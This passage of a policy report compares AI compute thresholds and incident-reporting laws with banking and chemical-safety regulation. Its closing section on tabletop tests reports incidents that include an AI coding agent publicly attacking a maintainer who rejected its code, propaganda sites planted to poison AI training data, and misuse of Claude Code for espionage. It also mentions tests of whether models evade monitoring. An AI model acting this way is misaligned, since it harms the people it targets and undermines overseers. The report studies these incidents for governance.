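| Duration | It lasts more than 24 hours, or a service that supports a critical function is down for more than two hours |
| Geography | It affects two or more member states |
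| Data | It damages data in a way that harms the firm's business or its compliance with the law |
| Reputation | For example, it attracts media coverage or repeated complaints |
| Cost | It costs, or is likely to cost, more than €100,000 |

The firm must send a first notice within four hours of classifying the incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. Under the intrusion rule, a bank must report a break-in to its critical systems if data might be lost, even without proof of harm. By contrast, a California AI developer that has the weights of its best model stolen has nothing to report until the theft leads to an injury.

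Firms must also treat smaller incidents as one major incident if they share the same apparent root cause, occur at least twice within six months, and pass the tests together. Suppose a faulty AI model blocks legitimate payments for 6% of a bank's clients in March and a different 6% in June, and costs the bank €60,000 each time. Neither incident passes any test alone, but together they affect 12% of clients and cost €120,000, so the bank must report them. Firms have to check for such patterns every month, although the smallest are exempt.

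This rule would be a useful model for California's definition, which counts only the harm from "a single incident", but it would still miss many standing conditions. DORA defines an incident as an unplanned event that compromises the security of a firm's systems, so a lending model that works as intended but rejects slightly too many applicants from one group would not count as an incident, however often this happened.

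DORA puts the reporting duty on the bank, and the supplier has no matching duty. If an AI provider went down and 40 banks reported it, regulators could see that all 40 reports involved the same company. Outside finance, the same outage might go unreported.

### What carries over to AI

Bank regulators can work from audited accounts. Large banks report their assets, funding and links to other firms every quarter on standard forms, and the law lets officials check the figures. AI developers estimate their own training compute, and the rules on what to count still differ between the EU and US states. The Basel-style plan to tie AI duties to a developer's footprint would need a general register of which businesses depend on which AI model, and none exists. Europe could start with banks, since the DORA registers should already list banks' contracts with AI suppliers.

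A bank below a threshold still has a supervisor. About eight people supervised SVB while it was in the lighter group, and they could inspect it and order changes. The state laws provide no comparable supervisor for an AI developer below 10^26 FLOP, so a badly placed threshold does more harm in AI than in banking. Even above the threshold, state officials mostly receive documents. They could not have done what the Fed failed to do at SVB, because the acts give them no power to order a developer to fix a weakness before it breaks the law.

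The lessons from banking apply most directly to fast growth. SVB tripled in size in two years, too quickly for a timetable that regulators had designed for slower-growing companies. AI developers can grow even faster, so California's revenue test, which uses the previous calendar year's revenue, could lag in the same way. The EU's two-week notification rule is better suited to fast growth.

SVB passed its stress tests more easily after its managers changed the assumptions. A large AI developer in California could likewise weaken the safety framework it writes for itself. The developer would have to publish the change, whereas SVB's changes were not public. That helps, but outsiders would need to understand the tests well enough to object.

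Fixed thresholds also go out of date in both banking and AI. Michelle Bowman, who now leads supervision at the Fed, told Congress on 1 December 2026 that some dollar thresholds had not changed in four decades, and that economic growth pushes banks over them even when the banks' relative size and risk have not changed. The Fed is drafting a rule to update the thresholds every five years, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*. A five-year cycle would be far too slow for compute thresholds. Better training methods can also make compute thresholds too loose while cheaper chips make them too strict, and dollar thresholds for banks rarely face such opposing changes at the same time.

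## Historical record: chemical safety and pollution law

Chemical safety thresholds don't drift the way thresholds in dollars or FLOP do, because a pound of chlorine is as poisonous today as it was in the 1980s. Regulators can list dangerous substances, set a quantity for each and leave the numbers alone for decades. They can also write clear event triggers, because a leak is easy to define. American and European rules apply both kinds of trigger to the same sites, and economists have measured the effect of pollution liability on what firms do.

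### Leaks, stocks and yearly totals

Congress passed the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act (EPCRA) in 1986, two years after a gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people living nearby. The Environmental Protection Agency's *Guide to EPCRA* (2025) divides the law into emergency planning, release notices, chemical inventories and a public register of toxic emissions.

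The release notice has an event trigger. A site that accidentally releases more than the "reportable quantity" of a listed substance must immediately notify state and local emergency officials and follow up in writing, even if the leak hurts nobody. EPA's *Summary of EPCRA Regulations and Stakeholder Responsibilities* (2022) counts more than 1,000 listed chemicals. The written reports are open to the public, according to EPA's *EPCRA Emergency Release Notifications*, whereas California exempts AI developers' incident reports from public records requests.

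This part of EPCRA covers only releases that expose people beyond the site boundary (Alberini and Austin 1998, *Strict Liability as a Deterrent in Toxic Waste Management*). It misses accidents that stay inside the building, which may reveal just as much about how the company works. Failures inside an AI laboratory pose a similar problem.

The inventory duty is triggered by structure, in this case the amount of a chemical in stock. EPA's *EPCRA Enforcement Programs and Priorities* gives the threshold as 10,000 pounds for most hazardous chemicals, and as 500 pounds or a lower figure specific to the substance for "extremely hazardous" ones. EPA counts the amount present "at any one time", so a single day above the threshold triggers the duty. A chemical company therefore cannot avoid it by reducing its stock for a year-end count, as the largest banks did by shrinking their balance sheets.

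The register, called the Toxics Release Inventory, covers pollution that involves no accident. It applies to sites with at least ten full-time employees, in about 400 industries, that use more than a set amount of a listed chemical in a year (Akey and Appel 2020, *The Limits of Limited Liability*). These sites must report how many pounds they released into the air, water and ground, including routine releases that broke no rule.

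### Risk plans and the Seveso tiers

The US Risk Management Program, which EPA runs under the Clean Air Act to prevent chemical disasters, lists 77 toxic and 63 flammable substances. A site that holds more than the threshold quantity of any of these in a single process must work out its worst-case release, run an accident prevention programme and send EPA a plan, which it renews at least every five years. In 1999, the first year of the programme, about 14,500 sites had to file plans. Just over 1,100 of them, or one in 13, reported a total of about 1,900 accidents from the previous five years.

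The EU's Seveso directive is named after an Italian town where a chemical plant released a cloud of dioxin in 1976. The current version, from 2012, names 48 substances and lists classes of hazard, such as explosive or acutely toxic. An unnamed chemical can therefore still fall under the directive because of its properties. Each entry has a lower and an upper quantity, with heavier duties above the upper one.

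Chlorine shows how the thresholds rise with the cost of the duty:

| Rule | Amount of chlorine that triggers it | What the site must do |
|---|---|---|
| EPCRA release notice | 10 pounds released within 24 hours | Notify officials at once, then report in writing |
| EPCRA inventory | 100 pounds on site on any day | File a yearly inventory with the state, local planners and the fire department |
| Toxics Release Inventory | 25,000 pounds made or processed in a year, or 10,000 pounds otherwise used | Report the year's total releases |
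| US Risk Management Program | 2,500 pounds in one process | Run a prevention programme and file a risk plan |
| Seveso, lower tier | 10 tonnes (about 22,000 pounds) on site | Notify the authority and write an accident prevention policy |
| Seveso, upper tier | 25 tonnes (about 55,000 pounds) on site | Also write a safety report and an emergency plan |

Under the Seveso directive, the operator divides the amount of each dangerous substance by its threshold and adds the results, and the site is covered if the total reaches one. A site with 6 tonnes of chlorine (threshold 10) and 25 tonnes of ammonia (threshold 50) scores 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1, so it is in the lower tier although neither gas alone would put it there. The American programme considers each substance separately. Seveso also counts substances that a process could foreseeably generate if it went out of control, whether or not the site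 normally stores them.

The Seveso directive also has an event trigger. National governments must report major accidents to the European Commission, including any that causes a death or involves at least 5% of the upper-tier quantity. They should also report near misses of particular technical interest.

### Accidents that the lists missed

In 1998 a runaway chemical reaction at a Morton International plant in Paterson, New Jersey, released heat that sped it up until it burst the vessel, injuring nine workers. The accident prompted a study by the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), which investigates chemical accidents but cannot make rules.

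CSB's *Improving Reactive Hazard Management* (2002) covers 167 serious accidents between 1980 and 2001 in which chemicals reacted out of control. Of these, 48 killed a total of 108 people. More than half of the 167 involved chemicals covered by neither EPA's risk programme nor the process safety standard of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). About 30% happened at plants that used chemicals in bulk but did not make them. Nearly 50 affected the public, the trade magazine ISHN reports.

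EPA's list did not include hydroxylamine, for example. A 1999 hydroxylamine explosion at Concept Sciences, near Allentown, Pennsylvania, killed a member of the public and damaged nearby businesses (CSB, *Incident Data*, 2003).

Adding hydroxylamine to EPA's list would not have solved the problem, because a reactive hazard often comes from a combination of substances or from the temperature and pressure of a particular process. Two chemicals that are harmless when stored separately can explode when mixed. The CSB concluded that lists were an inadequate basis for regulating these hazards and wanted OSHA to make companies evaluate the possible reactions in each covered process. A year later, neither OSHA nor EPA had decided whether to accept the CSB's recommendations, according to EHS Today's *Reactive Hazards* (2003).

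The CSB counted only reactive accidents and left out ordinary leaks of listed gases such as chlorine, so its study does not show that the lists missed half of all chemical accidents. OSHA's list included some reactive chemicals, but the CSB found that the instability ratings it relied on were not enough on their own to decide which reactive hazards to cover. A list can therefore be accurate about every substance on it and still miss many accidents of a kind it was partly meant to prevent.

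The best-known American failure came on 17 April 2013, when ammonium nitrate fertiliser exploded during a fire at the West Fertilizer Company in West, Texas. The explosion killed 15 people, 12 of them emergency responders, and injured more than 260. The Risk Management Program covered the site because of its ammonia tanks, but ammonium nitrate was not on the program's list, so the company's risk plan did not have to consider a fertiliser explosion.

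Other rules came closer to catching the hazard. EPCRA's inventory duty exempts fertiliser that a retailer holds for sale to the final customer, but the company had still told the state that it might store up to 270 tons of ammonium nitrate. The firefighters nevertheless had no plan for a detonation. As with Silicon Valley Bank's failed stress tests, officials had the warning and did not use it. A Department of Homeland Security anti-terrorism programme did list ammonium nitrate, and the site held far more than the threshold, but the company had never registered. A structure trigger that relies on firms to register can miss even a firm well above its threshold.

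A rule can also list the right substance but set the threshold too high to cover a dangerous site. Seveso lists ammonium nitrate, but its lower tier starts at 350 tonnes for technical grades and 1,250 tonnes for fertiliser that meets a detonation-resistance standard. The maximum stock at West, about 245 tonnes, would have been below both. Only contaminated or rejected material has a much lower threshold, 10 tonnes. The EU added that category in 2003, after such material exploded at a factory in Toulouse and killed about 30 people.

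### Staying below the line

A site can avoid an inventory duty by taking smaller, more frequent deliveries. Reducing stock is partly the purpose of the rule, because a smaller stock makes a smaller explosion, but the extra deliveries put more tankers on the road.

This behaviour is hard to measure from official reports because a site below the threshold files nothing. If a plant cuts its yearly use of a solvent from 10,100 pounds to 9,900, it drops out of the Toxics Release Inventory for that chemical. The national total then falls by everything the plant used to report, although the air is barely cleaner. The decline in reported emissions therefore overstates the law's effect.

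Akey and Appel cite a 1996 study by Brehm and Hamilton, who found that violations of the register's rules were concentrated at sites with small releases and took this as a sign of ignorance more than evasion. EPA can punish a firm for a false report but not for reporting high releases, so a firm gains little from lying unless it fears bad publicity. But the study looked only at violations, so it does not cover firms that legally avoid reporting by keeping their use at 9,900 pounds, just under the reporting threshold.

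Firms can also reduce their legal exposure by moving a dangerous activity to a smaller company. In 1973 Allied Chemical moved production of the pesticide Kepone to Life Sciences Products, a small firm that two former Allied employees owned and ran. Kepone dust covered the plant's floor, and both companies illegally discharged the chemical into the James River. EPA fined Life Sciences $3.8 million, but by then the company was worth $32 (Alberini and Austin, *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, 1999). California's affiliate rule for AI developers would cover a subsidiary, but probably not an independent contractor like Life Sciences.

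### Strict liability and spills

Alberini and Austin studied whether making polluters pay reduces spills. The federal Superfund law of 1980 imposes strict liability, which makes those responsible for badly contaminated sites pay for the cleanup without proof that they were careless. Most states have similar laws for less serious sites, but not all imposed strict liability. The number that did rose from 27 in 1987 to 40 by 1995, while the rest relied on negligence.

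A simple comparison suggests that strict liability increases injuries from spills. In federal spill records from 1987 to 1995, states with strict liability had more than twice as many injuries as otherwise similar states without it. Allowing for fixed differences between states reduced the gap to about 40%.

They prefer the explanation that states with bad spills are more likely to adopt strict liability. They therefore estimated how likely each state was to adopt it, based on past spills, past injuries, the state's mix of industries and other features, and used this probability in place of the actual law. The effect then reversed, and strict liability was associated with fewer injuries. Injuries also fell slowly over the years in states with strict liability. A later version, *Accidents Waiting to Happen* (Austin and Alberini, 2001), reports fewer and less severe releases under strict liability,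 again only after the same kind of correction.

The result depends heavily on that correction. Past spills help predict which states adopt strict liability, but they probably also help predict future spills directly, because a state's factories change slowly, and the method has trouble separating these two effects. Studies of AI incident laws will have the same problem. California is home to several of the largest AI developers, so a count of reported incidents by state could easily make its law look harmful.

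The spill data also show the limits of event reports. For many spills the quantity is missing or recorded as zero, and most records lack a full account of the cause. The 1998 paper used the number of spills because the data on their size were too poor. For acids, ammonia and chlorine, it found that small firms accounted for a disproportionate share of spills under strict liability, which fits the judgment-proof problem. For halogenated solvents, used mainly for degreasing, the type of liability made no detectable difference.

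### When parent companies stopped paying

Superfund cleanups can cost more than the polluter has. The average cleanup costs $43 million, according to Akey and Appel. The cleanup of Love Canal, the leaking landfill in Niagara Falls that prompted the Superfund law, took 21 years and cost $400 million. EPA claimed $4.8 billion from Lyondell, $3.6 billion from Asarco and $2.1 billion from Chemtura. All three filed for bankruptcy, and EPA recovered a fraction of each claim.

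Akey and Appel measured what happens when this kind of liability gets weaker. Until 1998, appeals courts disagreed about when a parent company must pay for cleaning up after an insolvent subsidiary. Courts in some regions held the parent liable if it controlled the subsidiary or could have, while others required abuse of the corporate form, such as fraud. The Supreme Court settled the question in *United States v. Bestfoods* by rejecting the broader tests. The ruling gave more protection to parents with plants in the stricter regions and changed little elsewhere.

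Their data cover 6,953 parent companies from 1994 to 2003. They compared plants with the same parent, and plants that used the same chemicals, across the two kinds of region. In the five years after the ruling, toxic emissions into the ground rose by 5% to 9% at plants whose parents had gained protection, relative to the others. The increase was about 17% where the parent was a listed company. Plants without a parent company showed no increase, which makes a regional explanation such as a local boom less likely.

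Plants made 15% to 17% fewer of the equipment and process changes that reduce waste. Output and employment did not change measurably, so the extra pollution did not come from extra production. The effect was concentrated in subsidiaries close to insolvency, where a parent's protection from liability matters most.

The increase in emissions is modest, but it happened even though another federal law already regulated how operating plants disposed of hazardous waste. This supports the economists' argument for using regulation and liability together. Akey and Appel could measure the effect of liability only because a structure trigger had made thousands of plants report their emissions to the Toxics Release Inventory every year.

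### Bonds for Texas oil wells

Texas tried to solve the judgment-proof problem directly. An oil or gas well must be plugged with cement when it stops producing, or it can leak methane and contaminate groundwater. A small operator can avoid the expense by going bankrupt, which leaves the state with an "orphan" well. A 2001 law required every operator to post a bond or similar financial security. Operators had to comply when they renewed their yearly licences, between March 2002 and February 2003.

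Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, found large improvements among small firms and a shift of production to larger ones with better environmental records. According to the paper's online appendix, 14.9% of producers left the industry in the year the rule took effect, up from 9.2% the year before. The exit rate rose from 16.5% to 28.3% among the smallest fifth of firms and from 7.0% to 7.1% among the largest fifth.

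Exiting firms together orphaned about 16 wells a month before the rule and about three a month after it. Violations of water protection rules fell by about 23%. Blowouts, which are uncontrolled releases of oil or gas from a well, fell by 69% relative to the number of active drilling rigs. Some of that decline might have happened without the rule, and the estimate dropped to 51% when Boomhower used neighbouring Louisiana as a comparison. He could not reliably match blowouts to individual firms, so this result is less certain than the one for orphan wells.

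The bond worked partly by driving out bad operators. A bond issuer that may have to pay for a firm's damage has a reason to check the firm's finances and safety record before setting a price. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) notes that the small drillers with the worst environmental records left the market. The drawback was that the smallest 80% of firms cut their output by about 5%.

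Bonds did not eliminate orphan wells. Texas still had nearly 8,900 of them in 2025, among more than 150,000 inactive wells, and at least eight had burst with brine since October 2024, according to The Texas Tribune (2025). New state plugging rules take effect in September 2027.

Owners can also still sell old wells to firms that are unlikely to plug them. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, followed hundreds of thousands of wells in Texas and three other states from 1992 to 2023. About 8% change operators in a typical year, and low-revenue wells tend to go to smaller firms. According to NBER's summary, *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026), an idle well was 5 percentage points less likely to have been plugged five years after a transfer than one that had stayed with its owner. A sale can also have an innocent reason, because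 a small firm with lower costs may keep a poor well running for longer. Wells that went to small firms were more likely to stay in production.

### Applying the chemical record to AI

The quantity of a listed chemical is a much better guide to danger than training compute. Doubling a stock of chlorine roughly doubles what can escape, and the gas behaves the same way whoever owns it. Training compute has no such fixed relation to what a model can do. Yet the chemical lists missed more than half of the reactive accidents in the CSB's study, and the Risk Management Program did not cover the ammonium nitrate at West. A compute threshold will probably miss more. AI regulators do have one advantage, since they need to track at most a few dozen developers, compared with EPA's 14,500 sites.

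The CSB's criticism of lists applies most closely to AI systems that combine several models or connect one to powerful tools. Seveso's addition rule would partly address this problem. If a company trained five models with 8 × 10^25 FLOP each, every model would be below California's 10^26 line, but together they would score 5 × 0.8 = 4 under an addition rule. The rule suits gases better than models, because two toxic gases that escape together do more harm than either would alone, whereas five unrelated chatbots may be no more dangerous than one. It would make more sense for AI if it counted only models that a company runs together.

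EPCRA's release notice is easier to copy. It is triggered when a dangerous quantity of a chemical escapes, without proof of injury, and the theft of a frontier model's weights is a similarly well-defined event. A similar rule would require the company in the earlier example, which discovers a theft but knows of no victims, to report it at once. The federal spill records show that low thresholds can lead to gaps in the information collected, so the rule would also need to require a proper follow-up on the cause.

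The evidence on liability comes from harms frequent enough to measure. Superfund and the Texas bonds changed how firms dealt with spills, leaks and abandoned wells, and similar rules may well do the same for the more ordinary harms of AI, such as data leaks or faulty agents. This record provides little evidence about a catastrophe that has never happened. Bond issuers in Texas could look up an operator's violations, whereas an AI insurer has no comparable record for the risk that a model will help with a biological attack. A bond requirement for AI would also fall hardest on start-ups. The burden on small firms did some good in Texas because the worst operators left, but it is harder to tell in advance which small AI companies are careless.

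Pollution is also the closest historical match for a standing condition. Chemicals seeped through the ground at Love Canal for years before the site became a national scandal, and nobody could have dated the incident to a particular day. The Toxics Release Inventory requires firms to report their total releases every year, whether or not anything has gone wrong. For the screening software that rejects slightly too many applicants from one group, a similar rule would mean publishing rejection rates by group every year. New York City already requires something like this for automated hiring tools, under the policy that led to "null compliance". Like that policy, the inventory relies on firms to work out whether they are covered, but it sets the thresholds in employees and pounds of chemicals, which an inspector can check.

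## Measurements: how many advanced models compute thresholds catch

There is no public register of training compute like the Toxics Release Inventory, and developers rarely publish how much they use, so counts of covered models rely on outside estimates. Many of these come from Epoch AI, a research group that estimates training compute from evidence such as the number of chips a company used and how long it ran them.

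### Counts and forecasts

According to CSIS, as of May 2026 Epoch AI tracked three models above 10^26 FLOP (xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5) and about fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. By this count, the EU presumption covered about eighteen models and the American threshold three. All three dated from 2025, the newest from July, so the list had gained no models above 10^26 in ten months of rapid progress.

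The lower count is probably much too small. By June 2025, Epoch AI had already identified more than 30 models that it believed were above 10^25 FLOP. A model's training compute doesn't shrink afterwards, so the two counts must be based on different rules for which models to include. The most likely explanation is that the larger count includes models that Epoch AI judged to be over the threshold without having a precise estimate.

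Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast much larger numbers in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025). By the end of 2028 they expected 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP and 45 to 148 above 10^26, with 90% confidence in each range. Going from three models above 10^26 to 45 would take more than one new model a month for about 31 months. They expected each year to add more models than the last, so a slow start doesn't refute their forecast. But the forecast for 10^26 now looks high, because it assumed developers would keep using their growing computing supply for larger training runs.

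### How many companies SB 53 covers

CSIS concludes that in practice California's law covers only xAI and OpenAI. TechCrunch, reporting the signing in September 2025, named OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind. The statute is fairly clear, so most of this disagreement is about unpublished facts.

It defines a frontier developer as a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model. The definition has no end date. A company that has trained one model above 10^26 FLOP therefore remains a frontier developer even if all its later models are smaller and it has withdrawn the large one. The revenue test works differently, since it looks at the preceding calendar year, and a company can stop being a "large" frontier developer after a bad year. (xAI probably passes it easily, because it merged with the social network X in 2025 and the test counts affiliates' revenue.)

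The CSIS figure is therefore a minimum. Google's revenue is hundreds of times the required $500 million, so its main duties depend on whether it has ever started a training run meant to pass 10^26, including for a model it never released. Google doesn't publish that information. Anthropic published a framework for complying with SB 53 in December 2025, which suggests that it considers itself covered. At least four companies are probably covered, and Meta's status is uncertain. The number should become clearer from 2027, when large developers must file ownership statements with officials in New York and Illinois.

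### What Anthropic disclosed

Kaplan said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP, so a few may have taken more. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, added that many used far less, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. In the LessWrong discussion that backslashN started, Vladimir Nesov guesses that the Mythos and Fable models exceeded 10^26 and that several of the Opus models did not.

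Nesov had earlier put the Opus 4 series at about 3 × 10^26, so the disclosure also shows how far off a careful outsider can be. Estimating compute from chips is difficult partly because outsiders must guess which number format the developer used. Nesov notes that Nvidia's newest chips perform 4.4 times as many operations on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. Kaplan says public estimates of his company's training compute have typically been too high.

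He also predicts, 机器之心 reports, that as AI makes research more productive, a developer could stay at the frontier without any single run above 10^26 FLOP, even if it did nothing to slow its own work. He still regards compute as perhaps the most important resource in AI research. Developers use it for experiments, artificial training data and reinforcement learning, and the size of any one run has become a poor guide to the result.

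If he is right, a 10^26 threshold will continue to cover today's leading developers because of models they have already trained. But a company that reached the frontier in 2028 with efficient methods might never qualify as a frontier developer under the law, and would then owe none of its duties.

Since June 2026, Anthropic has called for lowering the threshold for large developers to 10^25 FLOP. By the May 2026 counts, this would raise the number of covered models from three to about eighteen. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected on 30 November that a 10^25 threshold could burden smaller developers and help richer rivals. He put the leading models at about 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold.

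His figure may be right for the largest runs, but Anthropic's disclosure four days later shows that it describes frontier models in general poorly. The worry about small developers depends on the rest of the law, because the expensive duties would still fall only on large companies if the revenue test stayed in place.

### How fast a fixed threshold drifts

Better training data, model designs and training methods keep reducing the computing needed to reach a given level of ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by Anson Ho and colleagues, estimates that the training compute required falls about sixfold a year. This is faster than earlier studies had found, including Epoch AI's 2024 estimate of about threefold. AI companies test their models on different benchmarks, so Ho and colleagues used the overlaps to place all the models on one scale of ability, then compared how much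 training compute models from different dates needed to reach the same score.

At a steady rate, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take 10^26 / 6^t after t years:

| Years from now | FLOP needed if the requirement falls sixfold a year | FLOP needed if it falls threefold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 3.7 × 10^24 |

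A model as capable as one trained with 10^26 operations today would fall below the EU threshold after about 15 months at the sixfold rate, or about 25 months at the threefold rate. Anthropic's proposal to cut the threshold tenfold would offset the same 15 or 25 months of progress. Any new figure that California's legislators pass would normally not take effect until January 2028.

These dates are rough. The rate is an average over general benchmarks, and the compute needed for a particular dangerous ability could fall faster or more slowly. The estimate also depends on the outside compute figures that Kaplan says are too high. If outsiders have overestimated the compute of recent models more than that of old ones, the true rate is faster than sixfold. A more efficient method also helps only those who know it, so a small company may be a year or more behind the laboratory that discovered it.

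Critics can call the same compute threshold both too high and too low because they worry about different things. If training efficiency improves sixfold a year, in two years 10^26 FLOP would train a model as capable as one that takes 3.6 × 10^27 FLOP today. A 10^26 threshold would then be too high for someone worried about a specific ability, since models could reach it with less compute, and too low for someone worried only about the frontier, where the largest training runs keep growing.

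A threshold that tracks a specific ability would have to fall sixfold every year. After two years it would be 2.8 × 10^24 operations, low enough to cover many ordinary models from companies with no safety staff. A threshold that tracks the frontier would have to rise with the largest training runs. Kumar and Manning forecast that a threshold set at one tenth of the largest run so far would cover 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028. A regulator could manage that number, but the rule would end oversight of older abilities just as more people could afford to reproduce them.

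### Ability added at run time

A model also uses compute every time it answers. Older chatbots answered straight away, but since OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini in September 2024, many models have written out a long chain of reasoning before answering, in which they try an approach, check it and start again if it fails.

Generating one token, a fragment of a word, takes roughly two floating-point operations (FLOP) for each weight the model uses, so a model that uses 200 billion weights needs about 4 × 10^11 FLOP per token. A direct answer of 500 tokens takes 2 × 10^14 FLOP, and 50,000 tokens of reasoning take 2 × 10^16, a hundred times as much. The longer attempt may solve a problem that the short one gets wrong, even though the model's weights and training compute are the same.

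Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score. Since reasoning models arrived, the best score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. Part of the difference comes from extra reinforcement learning, which the state laws count as training compute. The rest comes from longer reasoning at run time, and the index does not separate the two.

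Anthropic's own version of the index, as reported by 机器之心, shows what a compute threshold misses:

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Score on Anthropic's index | Among Epoch AI's three models above 10^26 FLOP? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | No |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | No |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | No |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | Yes |

GPT-4o and o1 were equally good at predicting text after pre-training, but o1 scored 15.5 points higher. Of the four, only GPT-4.5 was on Epoch AI's list, and it scored 12 points below o3. The small model o1-mini scored 136.6 on Epoch AI's original index, almost the same as GPT-4.5's score on Anthropic's index. The two indexes give o1 and o3 similar scores, so the comparison is reasonable but inexact. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) cautions that Anthropic's tests used different settings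 for different models.

*Beyond Training* describes two more ways that capability now grows after training. Developers can give a modest model tools and a lasting memory so that it can work through a long task as an agent. They can also compress a capable model until it runs on an ordinary computer. The paper concludes that training compute does not determine capability at the frontier.

Adding run-time compute to the total would not fix this. The sum would mostly measure popularity, since a harmless chatbot with 100 million users uses far more compute than a dangerous model that one person runs for a week. The sum would also be unknown at release. Compute per answer is more relevant, but the user often chooses it, and the same model can be weak at one setting and strong at another.

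*Beyond Training* instead rates twenty possible controls on the companies that run models and finds that fifteen already have some commercial technology behind them. None would be adequate against a capable state that ran the model itself. Checking customers is also harder than it is for training, where a few identifiable clients book large clusters for weeks. Running models involves huge numbers of small automated requests, and inspecting them intrudes on users' privacy.

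Capability triggers depend on test results, which vary with how much run-time compute the testers allow. A model can therefore pass a safety test with little compute and show a dangerous ability later, when a customer uses more.

### Compute as a first filter

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler gave the standard defence of compute thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They argue that compute is quantifiable, that developers know it before training begins, that outsiders can in principle verify it, and that it correlates with what models can do. They accept that it is an imperfect proxy for risk and would use it only to select models for notification and testing, much as Transformer's two-stage proposal does. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, from the Institute for Law & AI, also treats compute as an initial filter.

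A filter of this kind limits the harm from catching too many models, but it does less about the models it misses, because nobody goes on to test them. When Heim and Koessler wrote, the most capable models were also usually the ones with the largest training runs, so a missed model seemed likely to matter little. The 2026 Claude models are a serious counterexample. Compute also looks harder to verify than it did, because public estimates were far from Anthropic's real figures, though a regulator with access to a company's records would do better than outsiders guessing from chip counts. Of the advantages of compute thresholds, early measurement has held up best.

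Ball and Ramakrishnan used o1-mini to argue that laws should not focus on individual models at all, whatever the threshold, and index scores since then strengthen their example. Kaplan's account also supports them. If compute still drives progress, but through thousands of experiments and reinforcement learning runs, a company's total spending should track its ability better than the size of its largest run. However, the sixfold yearly fall in cost adds to their own worry about companies that spend far less than $1 billion.

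Replacing compute with pretraining loss, the measure that Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI has proposed for common limits, would not fix the threshold's errors. A loss limit set between GPT-4.5 and o3 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the stronger o3. The 10^26 threshold has the same flaw. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet models all had a loss of 0.279, but their scores rose from 130 to 140.5. The evaluation group METR found that OpenAI's loss has fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than in earlier years, without a matching acceleration in ability.

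Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add measures that are available only after training: a general ability score, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. He wants independent evaluators inside the laboratories to test models before release, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to hosting them. He also supports a waiting period of some days before a new internal model is used in AI research. Such a system would probably have caught every model in the table above, but it would depend on access that no current state law gives officials and would cover only the laboratories that agreed to it.

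## Tabletop tests: which harms incident definitions miss

Once a threshold brings a company under a reporting law, its staff still have to recognise a reportable incident. Outsiders cannot yet count how often staff do, because California's reports are confidential and the New York and Illinois duties have not started. Researchers have therefore tested incident criteria on paper, much as a security team talks through an imagined attack in a tabletop exercise to find gaps in its plan.

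In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) applied criteria they had built to ten incidents and compared the results with the law as it stood in April 2026. They knew of no earlier test of this kind for AI. Gomez and Machado explain in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* that the criteria are for deciding when an incident needs governments to cooperate across borders. When a company must notify a state office is a different question, so the ten results don't directly show what SB 53 or the EU AI Act would catch.

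### Eight criteria and ten incidents

Gomez and colleagues started with 27 possible criteria from AI law, incident databases and the rules of other industries. They kept eight that bore on the decision, had a precedent somewhere, and used information that people would have at the time. They dropped the culprit's intent, for example, because it is rarely clear early on. An assessor takes the eight in order:

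1. Did AI help cause the incident?
2. Does existing law exclude the field, as it often does for the military?
3. Is the incident on a short list that calls for immediate escalation?
4. Does it share a root cause with earlier incidents? If so, the assessor judges them together.
5. What kind of harm occurred, and how severe was it on a five-level scale?
6. Does containing it require several countries to act?
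7. Does permanent damage in one country affect others?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a weakness in other systems or countries?

The assessor escalates an incident if it is on the short list, or if it crosses borders and its severity is at least level 4. The assessor issues an alert for less severe cross-border incidents and for informative near misses, and discards the rest.

Five of the ten incidents escalated. In one, a Chinese-linked group used Anthropic's Claude Code to spy on critical infrastructure in several countries. Two were Russian influence operations, one a network of fake news sites and the other a group of more than 280 websites that planted propaganda for AI models to train on. The other two were sexualised deepfakes that the chatbot Grok produced and psychological harm that some people suffer while using chatbots.

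Two incidents produced alerts. In one, security researchers took less than three minutes to get into an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, and found about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens. In the other, an AI coding agent researched and publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its code. Loss of developer control is on the short list, but nobody had identified the agent's operator or its underlying model.

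The three discarded cases appear to have failed at the first two steps. Indian police had stopped an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, but nobody had confirmed that AI played a part. Israel's reported use of AI to choose targets was military. In the third, OpenAI allegedly did not warn the authorities about a user whose violent chats its systems had flagged and who later carried out a school shooting. Gomez and colleagues treat ChatGPT in that case as a possible means of detection, not a cause.

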